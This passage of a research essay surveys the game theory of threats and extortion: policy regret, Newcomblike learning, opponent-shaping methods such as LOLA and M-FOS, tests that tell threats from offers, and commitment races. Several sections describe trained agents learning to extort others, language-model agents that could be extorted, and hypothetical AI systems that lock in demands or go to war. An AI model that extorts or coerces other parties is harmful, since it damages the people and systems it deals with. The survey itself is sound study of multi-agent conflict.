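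Powers and colleagues accept that no learner can do well against arbitrarily strange opponents. A designer therefore has to guess what kind of opponent the learner will meet, and protect the learner in case the guess is wrong. For two-player games, they propose that a learner should get nearly the best possible payoff against a chosen set of opponents, reach an efficient outcome against a copy of itself, and get at least its security level against any opponent.

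That last requirement is a problem for the target of a threat, which can secure its −2 per round in the demand game only by conceding. Powers and colleagues notice the same weakness in Chicken, where a player does best by always driving on if it knows that the other must secure its guaranteed payoff.

### How much data it takes

Suppose the outer process compares 10 dispositions, plays each against 100 opponents and lets each game last 1,000 rounds. This takes

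10 × 100 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 rounds

A payoff learner needs only the 1,000 rounds of its own game, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it gives in after five punishments. The outer process uses a million rounds but gets only 1,000 results from them, one for each combination of disposition and opponent.

To see how reliable these results are, suppose that 70% of threateners give up after five punishments and the rest never do. Always refusing then loses an average of about 1,518 per game, compared with 2,000 for conceding, but any single game of refusing loses either 25 or 5,000. With ten opponents per disposition, the outer process would wrongly rank conceding above refusing about 35% of the time. With 100 opponents, the error rate would fall to about 2%. Making each game ten times as long wouldn't reduce these errors, because they come from chance variation in how many of the sampled threateners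 give up.

When the two dispositions perform almost equally well, 100 opponents aren't enough to rank them reliably. If 62% of threateners give up, the outer process wrongly ranks conceding first more than a third of the time, although this mistake loses only about 85 per game.

Ten dispositions is also a small number. A slightly more flexible target might have separate probabilities of conceding at the start, after a concession, after a punished refusal and after an unpunished one. If each probability can take 11 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, there are 14,641 dispositions, and testing them all in the same way takes about 1.5 billion rounds. Most training methods avoid this by improving one disposition in small steps, which works only if those steps lead toward a resistant disposition.

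Running the trials against real threateners would also lead to large losses. If only half of them give up, refusing every time for 100 games loses about 251,000, or 51,000 more than conceding would have lost, and the designer learns only that conceding is better. Using simulated threateners avoids this loss, but the designer then has to decide what share of them give up, and that assumption largely determines which disposition wins.

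### Policy regret

Ordinary regret compares the player's actions with alternatives while keeping the opponent's moves as they were. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret, which counts how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. In its simplest form it is

L(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) − min L(y, y, …, y)

where L is the total loss over T rounds, x₁ to x_T are the actions the player took, and the minimum is over the single actions y that it could have repeated from the start. Both losses include the opponent's reactions.

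For example, suppose a threatener would give up after punishing twenty refusals, but the target concedes in all 100 rounds. The target loses 200 and, as we saw, has no ordinary regret. If it had always refused, it would have lost only 100, so the policy regret of conceding is 100.

A player can play badly and still have low ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues imagine an action that makes the opponent inflict the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does in that round. A player who repeats this action forever can have huge policy regret but has hardly any ordinary regret, because every alternative in a given round would have been just as bad.

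### Opponents who never forget

Low policy regret is a better goal for the target of a threat, but no algorithm can guarantee it against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose behavior depends only on the player's first move. Suppose that move is action A with probability p. The opponent inflicts no loss in the first round. In every later round it inflicts a loss of 1 if the player opened with A, and no loss otherwise. The player then loses about p per round on average, while a player who always took another action would lose nothing.

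If the player has two actions, the opponent can pick whichever one the player is more likely to open with, so p is at least one half. After the first round, the player's losses no longer depend on its actions. Its ordinary regret is zero.

Powers and colleagues describe a similar trap in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects forever. Another cooperates until the player first cooperates, then defects forever. No strategy does as well as possible against both, because the player has to choose its first action before it can tell them apart, and either choice makes one of them defect forever.

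A refusal can be irreversible in the same way. Suppose a threatener demands 2 per round until the target first refuses, then punishes it with a loss of 5 and demands 4 in every later round. Over 100 rounds, a target that always concedes loses 200, while one that refuses once and then concedes loses 5 + 99 × 4 = 401. If the threatener might instead be a bluffer who never punishes, refusing once is worthwhile only when the chance of meeting the unforgiving threatener is below about 50%. If the alternative to the bluffer were an ordinary threatener, who goes back to demanding 2 after punishing, that threshold would be more than 98%.

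To deal with such opponents, Powers and colleagues judge a learner against the best payoff still available after an initial period of exploration. This makes their standard achievable, but it leaves out the damage done by exploring. In the example, a target that refused once and now loses 4 per round would count as doing as well as it can.

An outer process can restart a simulated game to try both first moves against the same opponent, but the disposition it selects can't do this against a real opponent.

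### Opponents with limited memory

The impossibility proof assumes an opponent who remembers the first move indefinitely. If the opponent reacts only to the last few moves, Arora and colleagues show that a learner can keep its policy regret low by repeating each action for a block of rounds and updating its estimates once per block, using the block's average payoff.

Suppose a threatener punishes a refusal unless the target's three previous answers were also refusals. A learner that refuses once and then goes back to conceding always gets −5 for the refusal. If it keeps refusing, only the first three refusals bring punishment:

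| Refusals in a row | Average payoff from refusing |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.00 |
| 5 | −3.00 |
| 8 | −1.88 |
| 20 | −0.75 |

With blocks of eight or more rounds, the learner correctly finds that refusing is better than conceding. Longer blocks show this more clearly, but they allow fewer updates and increase the loss from a failed test. A block of 20 refusals against a threatener who never stops punishing loses 60 more than conceding.

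The general guarantee reflects this trade-off. If an algorithm's ordinary regret over n rounds is at most R(n), the opponent's memory is m rounds and each block lasts b rounds, then policy regret over T rounds is at most

b · R(T/b) + m · T/b + b

The first term is the ordinary regret of an algorithm that makes only T/b choices, each lasting a block of b rounds. The second covers the start of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. The third covers any rounds left over at the end. Each block has to be longer than the opponent's memory.

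For a standard algorithm choosing among a fixed number of actions, the best block length gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), whereas ordinary regret grows like √T. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed average policy regret falls to 0.01 per round after about a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for ordinary regret. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning has to be this slow.

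*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows like √T against a narrower class of opponents, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. These opponents must have a limited or steadily fading memory, and a small change in the learner's policy must cause only a small change in their response. The algorithm keeps following one policy until the data contradict the model it used to choose that policy.

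A threatener who calculates whether threats are worth making may not satisfy the last condition. In the demand game, such a threatener makes every demand of a target that refuses 39% of the time and none of a nearly identical target that refuses 41% of the time.

The two kinds of regret can also conflict directly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that, against some opponents with a memory of two or more rounds, any strategy that keeps one kind low makes the other grow in proportion to the length of the game. Powers and colleagues illustrate how the standards can differ with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always cooperates against it gets 3 per round. A no-regret player has to defect, because defecting always scores higher when the opponent's current move is held fixed, and it ends up with 1 per round.

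### When the threatener responds to the disposition itself

A threatener that can predict the target doesn't have to wait for it to refuse. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose payoffs depend directly on their policies as well as their actions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car learns to drive carefully. If it switches randomly between careful and aggressive driving from day to day, other drivers don't know which style it is using, and careful driving looks better. Once drivers know the car is always careful, they cut in front of it and its journeys take longer.

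The environments get their name from Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts a player's choice and fills a box accordingly. In Bell and colleagues' version, a player who takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average from taking one box and 5 + 10p from taking two. Taking two boxes gives 5 more at every value of p. But a player who always takes two boxes (p = 0) gets 5, while one who always takes one (p = 1) gets 10.

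Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner, such as a Q-learner, settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. Every action a ratifiable policy takes is the best one available, given that the player follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take two boxes, so the learner can't settle on the better policy of taking one.

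We can apply this to threats. Suppose 20% of threateners always make a demand, and each of the others makes one with a probability equal to the target's chance of conceding. All of them carry out their threats. For every 100 threateners, the target then faces the following:

| Chance that the target concedes | Threats received | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 |
| 25% | 40 | 170 |
| 50% | 60 | 210 |
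| 75% | 80 | 220 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 |

Once a threat arrives, conceding loses 2 and refusing loses 5, whichever row the target is in. Always conceding is therefore the only ratifiable policy, although it loses twice as much overall as always refusing. The argument holds only if refusers still receive some threats, because a refuser that received none would have no punishments to learn from.

The table also shows that an outer process that improves a disposition in small steps can get stuck. A target that starts by always conceding does worse if it concedes slightly less often, because it still receives nearly all the threats and now suffers some punishments. Its payoff doesn't improve until it concedes less than about 42% of the time. To find the best disposition, the outer process has to make a large jump or start with a target that already refuses often.

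Value-based learning sometimes works in these environments. Bell and colleagues report that in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some learners find the best policy, which is to choose at random, but that in other games the learner's policy never settles. As a possible remedy, they mention predicting the payoff of a whole policy instead of a single action, but say it isn't yet clear how practical this is.

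### Learning to steer another learner

If the threatener is also a learner, it and the target can each try to influence what the other learns. Opponent-shaping methods train a player to do this, and researchers have tested them mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, one that improves its own payoff and treats everyone else as part of the environment. It predicts the opponent's next adjustment and changes its own strategy to do well after that adjustment. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA players can learn tit-for-tat, whereas two naive learners usually learn to defect.

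LOLA needs access to the opponent's strategy and learning rule, and it looks only one or a few adjustments ahead. M-FOS, introduced by Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removes these restrictions by treating a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game. After each repeated game, M-FOS chooses the strategy for the next one, and training rewards it for its total payoff over 100 repeated games. The opponent's learning is therefore part of each trial in this outer process.

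The table gives average scores in the order of the players' names. The payoffs are from Clifton's versions of the games (in the Prisoner's Dilemma, −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection), except that a crash in Chicken gives each driver −100.

| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98, −1.98 | 0, 0 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.94, −0.97 |
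| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09, −1.09 | −85.96, −85.96 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner does worse against M-FOS than it would by always defecting. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates often, then alternates between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The naive learner adjusts too slowly to keep up. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that immediately finds the best reply, M-FOS learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy and scored −0.71.

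The result against LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimization methods and reported the better score. With the other method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so neither exploited the other.

In Chicken, LOLA learns to drive straight at its opponent. This makes naive learners swerve, but two LOLA players crash most of the time. M-FOS also swerves against LOLA, because it starts from a random strategy and, after a single adjustment, LOLA is committed to driving straight. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening strategy, it could shape LOLA first and the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

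A good starting strategy isn't enough if the player then learns naively. Lu and colleagues also trained a player that chooses only its starting strategy and then adjusts as a naive learner would. It learned to start close to tit-for-tat and did reasonably well against LOLA and naive learners. But M-FOS still got it to cooperate on bad terms, with M-FOS scoring −0.67 and the player −1.86.

### How training partners affect the result

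M-FOS learned to cooperate with itself only after Lu and colleagues trained it against naive learners and then gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. Later experiments confirm that a player's partners largely determine whether it learns to extort or cooperate.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained players on records that span many games, so that the players could observe how an opponent learns. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained a player against a "detective", a program that tries to find the best reply to the player's current strategy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training can produce shaping if the opponents are varied enough.

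| Experiment | Trained against | What the player learned |
|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | Naive learners | Extortion |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Other learning-aware players | Defection |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Both | Cooperation with each other and extortion of naive learners |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | The detective | Strategies that resemble extortion |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | The detective and itself | Tit-for-tat |
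| Weis and colleagues | Random fixed strategies | Fast adaptation, which another player can exploit |
| Weis and colleagues | A player that adapts in this way | Extortion |
| Weis and colleagues | Another learner | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues | Random fixed strategies and another learner | Cooperation |

Naive learners and best repliers both reward extortion because they come to accept any terms better than the alternative. When two extortioners meet, neither gives in so easily. But an extortioner cooperates more with a player who cooperates, so each makes cooperation more profitable for the other. Both therefore learn to cooperate more and gradually stop extorting.

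Meulemans and colleagues explain that players who train only with other learning-aware players end up defecting because they never see an opponent learn from one game to the next, so they can't discover that their own behaviour affects what opponents do later. Adding naive learners to the group gives them that experience, and even players who start by always defecting then learn to cooperate.

This also explains a surprising result with LOLA. When a LOLA player looks a few adjustments ahead, the simulated opponent still resembles another LOLA player, and the two learn to cooperate. When it looks many adjustments ahead, the simulated opponent has become a compliant naive learner. Two such LOLA players try to extort each other, and both do badly. A new naive learner trained against one of them learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

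### From adaptation to extortion and back to cooperation

Weis and colleagues broke this sequence into steps. They used small neural networks that take the whole record of the current game as input, so a network can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each game lasted 100 rounds. A player got 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone.

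A network trained against random fixed strategies learned to recognise each opponent and find a good reply within a single game. Weis and colleagues then froze that network and trained a new one against it, which learned to exploit the first network's quick adaptation to extort unfair cooperation from it. The extortioner scored about 0.9 per round when trained with a method that plans using a model of the game. When trained with a more standard method, it scored about 1.25, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

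They then paired two extortioners and kept training both. Each pushed the other to cooperate within the game, and training reinforced the change. Pairs trained with the planning method reached cooperation. Those trained with the standard method moved toward it at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

Training can also go through these steps even when researchers don't separate them. Weis and colleagues had networks play half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, and the networks learned to cooperate. They had to work out during play which kind of opponent they were facing. If the researchers told them the kind of opponent at the start, or removed the fixed strategies, the networks ended up defecting. They needed to practise adapting, even though adapting made them vulnerable to extortion.

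The planning method used 200,000 games for preparation and another 20,000 in each of 30 phases. At 100 rounds per game, one run takes 80 million rounds. The game had only two actions, and the network was tiny by current standards. In a more complicated game, Aghajohari and colleagues needed 48 hours per run on one high-end graphics processor.

### Resistance or extortion

Of the strategies in these experiments, tit-for-tat and similar ones come closest to resisting extortion. A tit-for-tat player can't fall far behind an extortioner, because it stops cooperating whenever the extortioner does. Like other ways of resisting, this benefits the player only if the extortioner adapts.

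Aghajohari and colleagues tested resistance more directly in the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. Their player, trained with both the detective and itself, averaged 0.33 against a copy of itself, almost the 0.34 of full cooperation. An opponent that searched for the best reply to this player also cooperated fully, but the same opponent found ways to exploit a player trained by POLA, an improved version of LOLA. The POLA player retaliated more effectively against an opponent that always took every coin. It got −0.03, compared with −0.11 for the new player and −0.31 for a player that never retaliated.

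Meulemans and colleagues' other test comes closer to teaching a player to stop punishing. Two players harvest apples, which grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware players taught naive ones to zap them less often and to do more of the cleaning. The naive players still earned more than they did against players trained by the other methods.

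These results don't guarantee that two players who can shape each other would stop making threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two extortioners both gain by moving from mutual defection to cooperation, but in the demand game, conceding only transfers a payoff of 2 from the target to the threatener. Both players want to avoid punishment, but each wants the other to back down. Sometimes neither does, as in LOLA's crashes in Chicken, although M-FOS learned to avoid crashing when it played against itself.

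Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, including in two 2025 papers that Weis and colleagues cite. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Segura and colleagues, uses M-FOS's approach of learning over many of the other player's updates. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche and colleagues, uses LOLA's approach of modeling those updates directly. Weis and colleagues expect their own findings to extend to large models, because these also adapt to what they read and train on varied tasks. If so, a language model that adapts well to each new opponent may also be easy to extort, unless its training includes opponents who try to extort it.

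## Telling threats from offers, sanctions and hazards

A policy of refusing threats helps an agent only if it can recognise them. An agent that refused whenever refusal might leave it worse off would stop buying food, break useful agreements and take no precautions against bad weather. It can't identify threats by looking at its own payoffs, because very different situations can produce the same payoffs.

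### Four situations with the same payoffs

In each of these situations, the target loses 2 by complying and 5 by not complying:

- An extortioner makes the demand from the demand game and punishes every refusal.
- A trader sells a month's heating fuel for 2. The fuel costs the trader 1, and a month without heating costs the target 5.
- A neighbour shares a drainage ditch with the target. If both help to clear it, each spends 2. If the target doesn't help, the neighbour leaves the ditch blocked, and the flood costs the target 5 and the neighbour 3. Clearing it alone would cost the neighbour 4.
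- It rains every day. Carrying an umbrella costs the target 2, and getting soaked costs it 5.

The situations differ in what happens to a target that everyone knows will never comply:

| | Target complies | Target doesn't comply | Everyone knows the target will never comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner (responsive) | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Trader | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Neighbour | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Rain | −2 | −5 | −5 |

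A payoff learner gets only the information in the first two columns, but it needs the third to distinguish the extortioner, which it should resist, from the other situations, where it should comply.

The other party's words don't determine whether they are making a threat either. In Schiller's film example, "I'm going home" is a threat if choosing a different film would make the speaker stay, but only an announcement if the speaker has just remembered leaving the oven on. A threatener who never states the condition can later deny having made a threat.

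### Tests for a threat

One possible test is whether the party who inflicts the harm loses by doing so. The extortioner loses 3. The trader would lose 1 by giving the fuel away, and the neighbour would lose 1 more by clearing the ditch alone than by letting it flood, so neither sacrifices anything to hurt the target. But if the neighbour also pays a lawyer to have the target fined for not helping, the test can't distinguish this sanction from extortion. The test also misses threats that can be carried out without loss, such as an extortioner's threat to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting raises its own payoff in that round.

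Another test is whether the harm would still occur if everyone knew that the target would ignore it. The rain would still fall, the trader would keep the fuel and the neighbour would leave the ditch blocked, but a responsive extortioner would stop. A committed extortioner would continue, so this test groups it with the rain. The neighbour would probably stop paying the lawyer, so the fine counts as a threat under this test, even if the fine keeps a useful arrangement going.

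It seems better to ask whether the target is worse off because others expect it to comply. The target gets −2 instead of 0 with the extortioner, but −2 instead of −5 with the trader and the neighbour, even if the neighbour relies on fines. This test fits the reason for refusing threats, which is that a reputation for complying attracts demands.

However, the answer depends on what the neighbour would do otherwise. If the neighbour would lose 6 in the flood instead of 3, they would rather clear the ditch alone and lose 4. A target known never to help would then lose nothing. By the last test, the neighbour's refusal to work alone therefore counts as a threat, although the neighbour only wants to share the work equally.

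A demand can count as extortion and still be fair or beneficial. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people can extort fair treatment, and says that many boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion on some views of the default. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency, which are technically extortion if an egoist would otherwise walk past. The average person is better off with these laws, and the essay suggests that this is why people accept them but condemn ordinary extortion. A target could decide which demands to resist based on whether they make the average person better off, though it would then sometimes comply when resisting would bring it a higher payoff.

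### Disputed defaults

All of these tests compare what happens with something that didn't happen. *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion relative to a default, the outcome if the extortioner does nothing. The extortioner must do best when the victim gives in, and the victim must prefer the default to giving in. Carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than the default, and the extortioner worse off than backing down would. The demand game meets every condition if the default is 0. The fuel sale doesn't, because a target without fuel is no worse off than its default of −5. But if the trader had given the target free fuel for years, the target might say that the default was 0 and that the new price was extortion.

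Philosophers have also found it hard to tell threats from offers. *Coercive Offers* discusses a test by Steiner, who ranks three outcomes for the recipient of a proposal: accepting it, rejecting it, and never receiving it. The proposal is a threat if never receiving it is best and rejecting it is worst. It is an offer if accepting it is best and rejecting it leaves the recipient as well off as never receiving it. If accepting is best and rejecting is worst, Steiner calls the proposal a "throffer". For example, an extortioner might pay the target 3 for compliance that costs 2, and still punish refusal. *Coercive Offers* objects that a proposal can be an offer even when rejecting it is better than accepting it, as with an insultingly low bid for a house.

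According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, Robert Nozick's baseline is the "normal and expected course of events". Someone makes a threat by proposing to make the consequences of an action worse than they would have been in that course. But what normally happens may itself be wrong. Suppose an owner beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for some service. This looks like an offer compared with an ordinary day, but it is a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 for a dose now also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out that Nozick uses the moral baseline for one of these cases and the normal course of events for the other.

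Normal behaviour also changes. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes Alan Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful and the right one depends on what we want to know.

I think the useful baseline for a target deciding whether to resist is what others would do if they expected it to refuse. This can be hard to work out even when nobody is lying. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to an adulterous couple. The photographer may have caught them by accident. Or perhaps photographers go wherever they like, but only those who happen to work near popular meeting places earn enough to stay in business. In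 that case, nobody has to intend extortion, but couples who pay still keep those photographers there, and fewer couples would be photographed if they never paid.

Each side also has a reason to argue for a default that favors it. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. The post concludes that agreeing on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is.

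### What the two mistakes cost

A learner that treats every punishment as extortion misses out on cooperation. When the Godfather strategy punished defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner with a memory responded by cooperating and earned nearly 3 per round. A learner that kept defecting would have earned about 1.

Threats may also help keep order in larger groups. *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017) simulated agents who played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could then fight their partners. "Avengers" fought defectors, "bullies" fought cooperators, "harassers" fought anybody and "pacifists" never fought. Agents who saw another agent win a fight then overestimated the winner's strength. The resulting system of mutual threats enforced cooperation and discouraged fights. However, the model assumes that agents cooperate when they feel weaker than their partner, so it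 doesn't show whether intimidation would have this effect on learners that responded differently.

The opposite mistake is to treat an extortioner as a hazard that refusal can't stop. Suppose the target doesn't know whether its losses come from an extortioner who would give up after 20 punishments or from a source that would never stop. Over 1,000 rounds, complying throughout loses 2,000. The target could instead refuse for 20 rounds and comply afterwards only if the harm continues. This loses 100 if the source is the extortioner and 2,060 if it isn't. Refusing first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of extortion is above about 3%.

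That calculation assumes that the target can safely go back to complying. If the source is a neighbour who will never cooperate again after being let down, a failed test loses 5,000, and the chance of extortion has to be above about 61% for testing to be worthwhile. A target should find out whether the source might be this unforgiving before testing.

A test can also be ambiguous when the harm stops. The neighbour who hired the lawyer might drop the fine but also stop clearing the ditch. The learner has to keep watching for lost cooperation after the punishment ends.

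### Opponents who make themselves mindless

If targets give way to anything they can't influence, an opponent can gain by making itself impossible to influence. It might rewrite its own program, or send a representative who has no authority to change the terms. The target then seems to face a hazard, like a rolling boulder, that it seems sensible to avoid.

One reply is that the target should consider why the opponent is inflexible. It should step aside for a real boulder, but resist an opponent that became inflexible because it expected targets to give in. Suppose the target will meet 10 natural hazards, and 40 opponents could make themselves inflexible if this would pay. The target's total losses depend on its policy and on whether the opponents foresee it:

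| Target's policy | Opponents foresee it | Opponents commit anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to everything inflexible | 100 | 100 |
| Resists everything inflexible | 50 | 250 |
| Gives way only to natural hazards | 20 | 220 |

The last policy is best if opponents foresee it. But it requires the target to know an opponent's history, which opponents will try to hide. For example, someone who has always enjoyed punishing people may seem like a natural hazard, even though whoever hired them did so on purpose. If opponents commit without considering the target's policy, as DiGiovanni warned they might, resisting them only adds to the losses.

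A mindless opponent, like any threatener that always punishes, stops profiting once 40% of its targets refuse, but this doesn't protect a target that resists alone.

### Recognising extortion from play

A target that can't see an opponent's history or program can still study its moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) developed a statistical method for this in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The method estimates how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, then measures how far these rates are from those of the nearest strategy that fits Press and Dyson's formula.

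Let p₁ be the player's rate of cooperation after mutual cooperation, p₂ after only it cooperated, p₃ after only the other player did, and p₄ after mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, the distance works out as

(3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ − 1)²/17 + p₄²

The extortioner from the earlier table has rates of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, which give a distance of exactly 0. A player that always cooperates has a distance of about 1.24.

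The method measures distance from the formula instead of requiring an exact fit because real records are noisy. In a 20-round example, an extortioner with a factor of 2 and true cooperation rates of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 had observed rates of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. The observed rates don't fit the formula exactly, but the distance is only 0.04, and the best-fitting extortion factor is 1.94.

To identify extortion, the method requires a factor above 1 as well as a small distance. Tit-for-tat, with rates of 1, 0, 1 and 0, also has a distance of 0, but its factor is 1, so it enforces equal scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the factor requirement separates a partner who punishes defection evenhandedly from one who takes an unequal share.

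Knight and colleagues applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies, with matches of 2,000 rounds repeated 60 times. Some of the results were:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Average score | Chance of beating an opponent | Share of mutual defection | Average distance from extortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved strategy that looks up past moves | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 1.06 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.77 |
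| Extortioner with a factor of 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Always defects | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | 0.06 |

The extortioner beat most of its opponents but scored poorly, because many matches ended in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with each other and behaved extortionately toward some of the weaker ones. Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that sophisticated strategies can recognise their opponents and defend themselves. The data show that these strategies treat different opponents differently, but their designers trained them to score well, so they may have learned useful responses to particular patterns without recognising extortion as such.

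The method has trouble with outcomes that never occur. If the opponent always cooperates, the record doesn't show how an extortioner would respond to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the assessed player's overall rate of cooperation. For the extortioner with a factor of 3, this raises the distance from 0 to about 0.41, which makes it harder to recognise when its victim complies fully. The same happens with tit-for-tat, whose average distance in the table is well above 0 because its partners often cooperate. A learner that has always conceded to a bluff would have a similar gap in its record.

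Users of the method also have to choose how small a distance counts as suspicious. A player that always defects has a distance of 0.06, barely more than the 0.04 of the extortioner in the 20-round example, and only its best-fitting factor, about −2.9, rules it out as an extortioner. The method tests for one mathematical pattern in one game. It doesn't estimate how much payoff the opponent loses by punishing, or whether the opponent would stop punishing if the target kept refusing.

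### When two firm players meet

Even honest players who only want to resist unfair demands can end up in conflict if they disagree about what is fair. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post about the dangers of committing too early, imagines two AI systems that go to war when they meet because each has resolved to punish bullying but they define it differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get.

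For example, suppose two players are dividing 100 units, and the second can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each player 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player two-thirds of its maximum, which is 66.7 for the first and 33.3 for the second. If each player insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7. Each sees the other as a bully, although both follow a reasonable rule.

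Early commitment makes such collisions more likely. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver gets 1 by driving on alone, −1 by swerving alone and −10 in a crash, and both get 0 if both swerve. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to driving on, and that an uncommitted opponent will swerve. Committing is then worth

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

while swerving is worth −0.05. Both drivers therefore commit, and both get −10. Waiting to see whether the other had committed would have prevented this, but a driver who waits also risks having to swerve.

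*The Commitment Races problem* argues that players who choose only by expected consequences are especially prone to this. They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to commitments they have learned about. Each therefore wants to commit before learning too much about the other, although both would benefit from learning more first. One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee the danger, but the post argues that the pressure is greatest early on, before they have thought it through. Another is that costly fights are rare among people, but the post argues that a program may be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can. The post describes these claims as weakly held.

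*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can see the worse one's commitments and has to respond to them. Clifton points out that transparency lets players notice when the other side is preparing a commitment, but also makes committing more useful, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver.

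### Ways to avoid a collision

Letting players withdraw commitments that turn out to be incompatible can leave them open to exploitation. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. They could agree to withdraw their demands in such a case, but a system that knows the other will back down can demand more and refuse to back down itself. Choosing whether to withdraw is then like choosing whether to swerve in Chicken.

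Players could also agree on a default before they commit, though this works only if they meet early enough and both accept it. If they disagree about what is fair, a player could concede with a limited probability, which would at least prevent the disagreement from causing a conflict every time. In the 100-unit example, the first player could accept an even split just under two-thirds of the time without making it profitable for the second to insist on it.

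Renegotiation keeps the original demands but replaces the conflict with a less harmful outcome. It works only if both sides propose the same outcome. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems agree to fight without a doomsday device that one of them would otherwise set off.

The danger is that players will bargain harder once conflict costs them less. In Clifton's game of Chicken, each driver drives on 10% of the time in the equilibrium where both randomize. Suppose an agreement reduces the loss from a crash from 10 to 2:

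| | Chance that each driver drives on | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| Agreement, with unchanged behaviour | 10% | 1% | −0.02 |
| Agreement, with a new equilibrium | 50% | 25% | −0.50 |

If the drivers adapt fully to the milder crash, the agreement leaves both of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects players to join such an agreement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It hasn't settled exactly how to define that condition or what it would require of AI developers.

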